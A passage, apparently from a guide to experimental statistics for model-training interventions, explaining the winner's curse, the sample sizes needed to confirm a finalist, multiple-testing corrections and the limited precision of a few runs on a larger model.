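3. On a larger model, trained for as long as the developer plans to train the real one, since effects can shrink with longer training.

The winner's curse can also make a follow-up study too small. If the winning intervention appeared to remove five points, the formula for comparing two groups gives 14 runs per group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting that effect. But if the true effect is the corrected 3.4 points, 14 runs per group will detect it only about 61 per cent of the time, and a useful intervention may seem to have failed. A 90 per cent chance of detecting 3.4 points requires 30 runs per group.

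Each additional finalist increases the number of runs needed for confirmation. With one finalist, the team would need 42 runs in total to detect a reduction of four points with 90 per cent probability. With three finalists and a correction for three tests, it would need 27 runs for each finalist and 27 for the control. That is 108 in total, more than in the original study. If the team does test three finalists, it should report all three results. Reporting only the best would mean selecting a winner again, which adds a bias of about 0.65 points when each finalist has 27 runs and there are no real differences between them.

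On the larger model, the team may be able to do only three runs with the intervention and three without. If the noise is the same as on the small model, the comparison has a standard error of 3.3 points. That is precise enough to check an effect of 15 points, but the estimate of a four-point effect could easily come out near zero or near eight. For an effect that small, the team should report the interval and shouldn't claim that the effect has transferred just because the estimate has the right sign.
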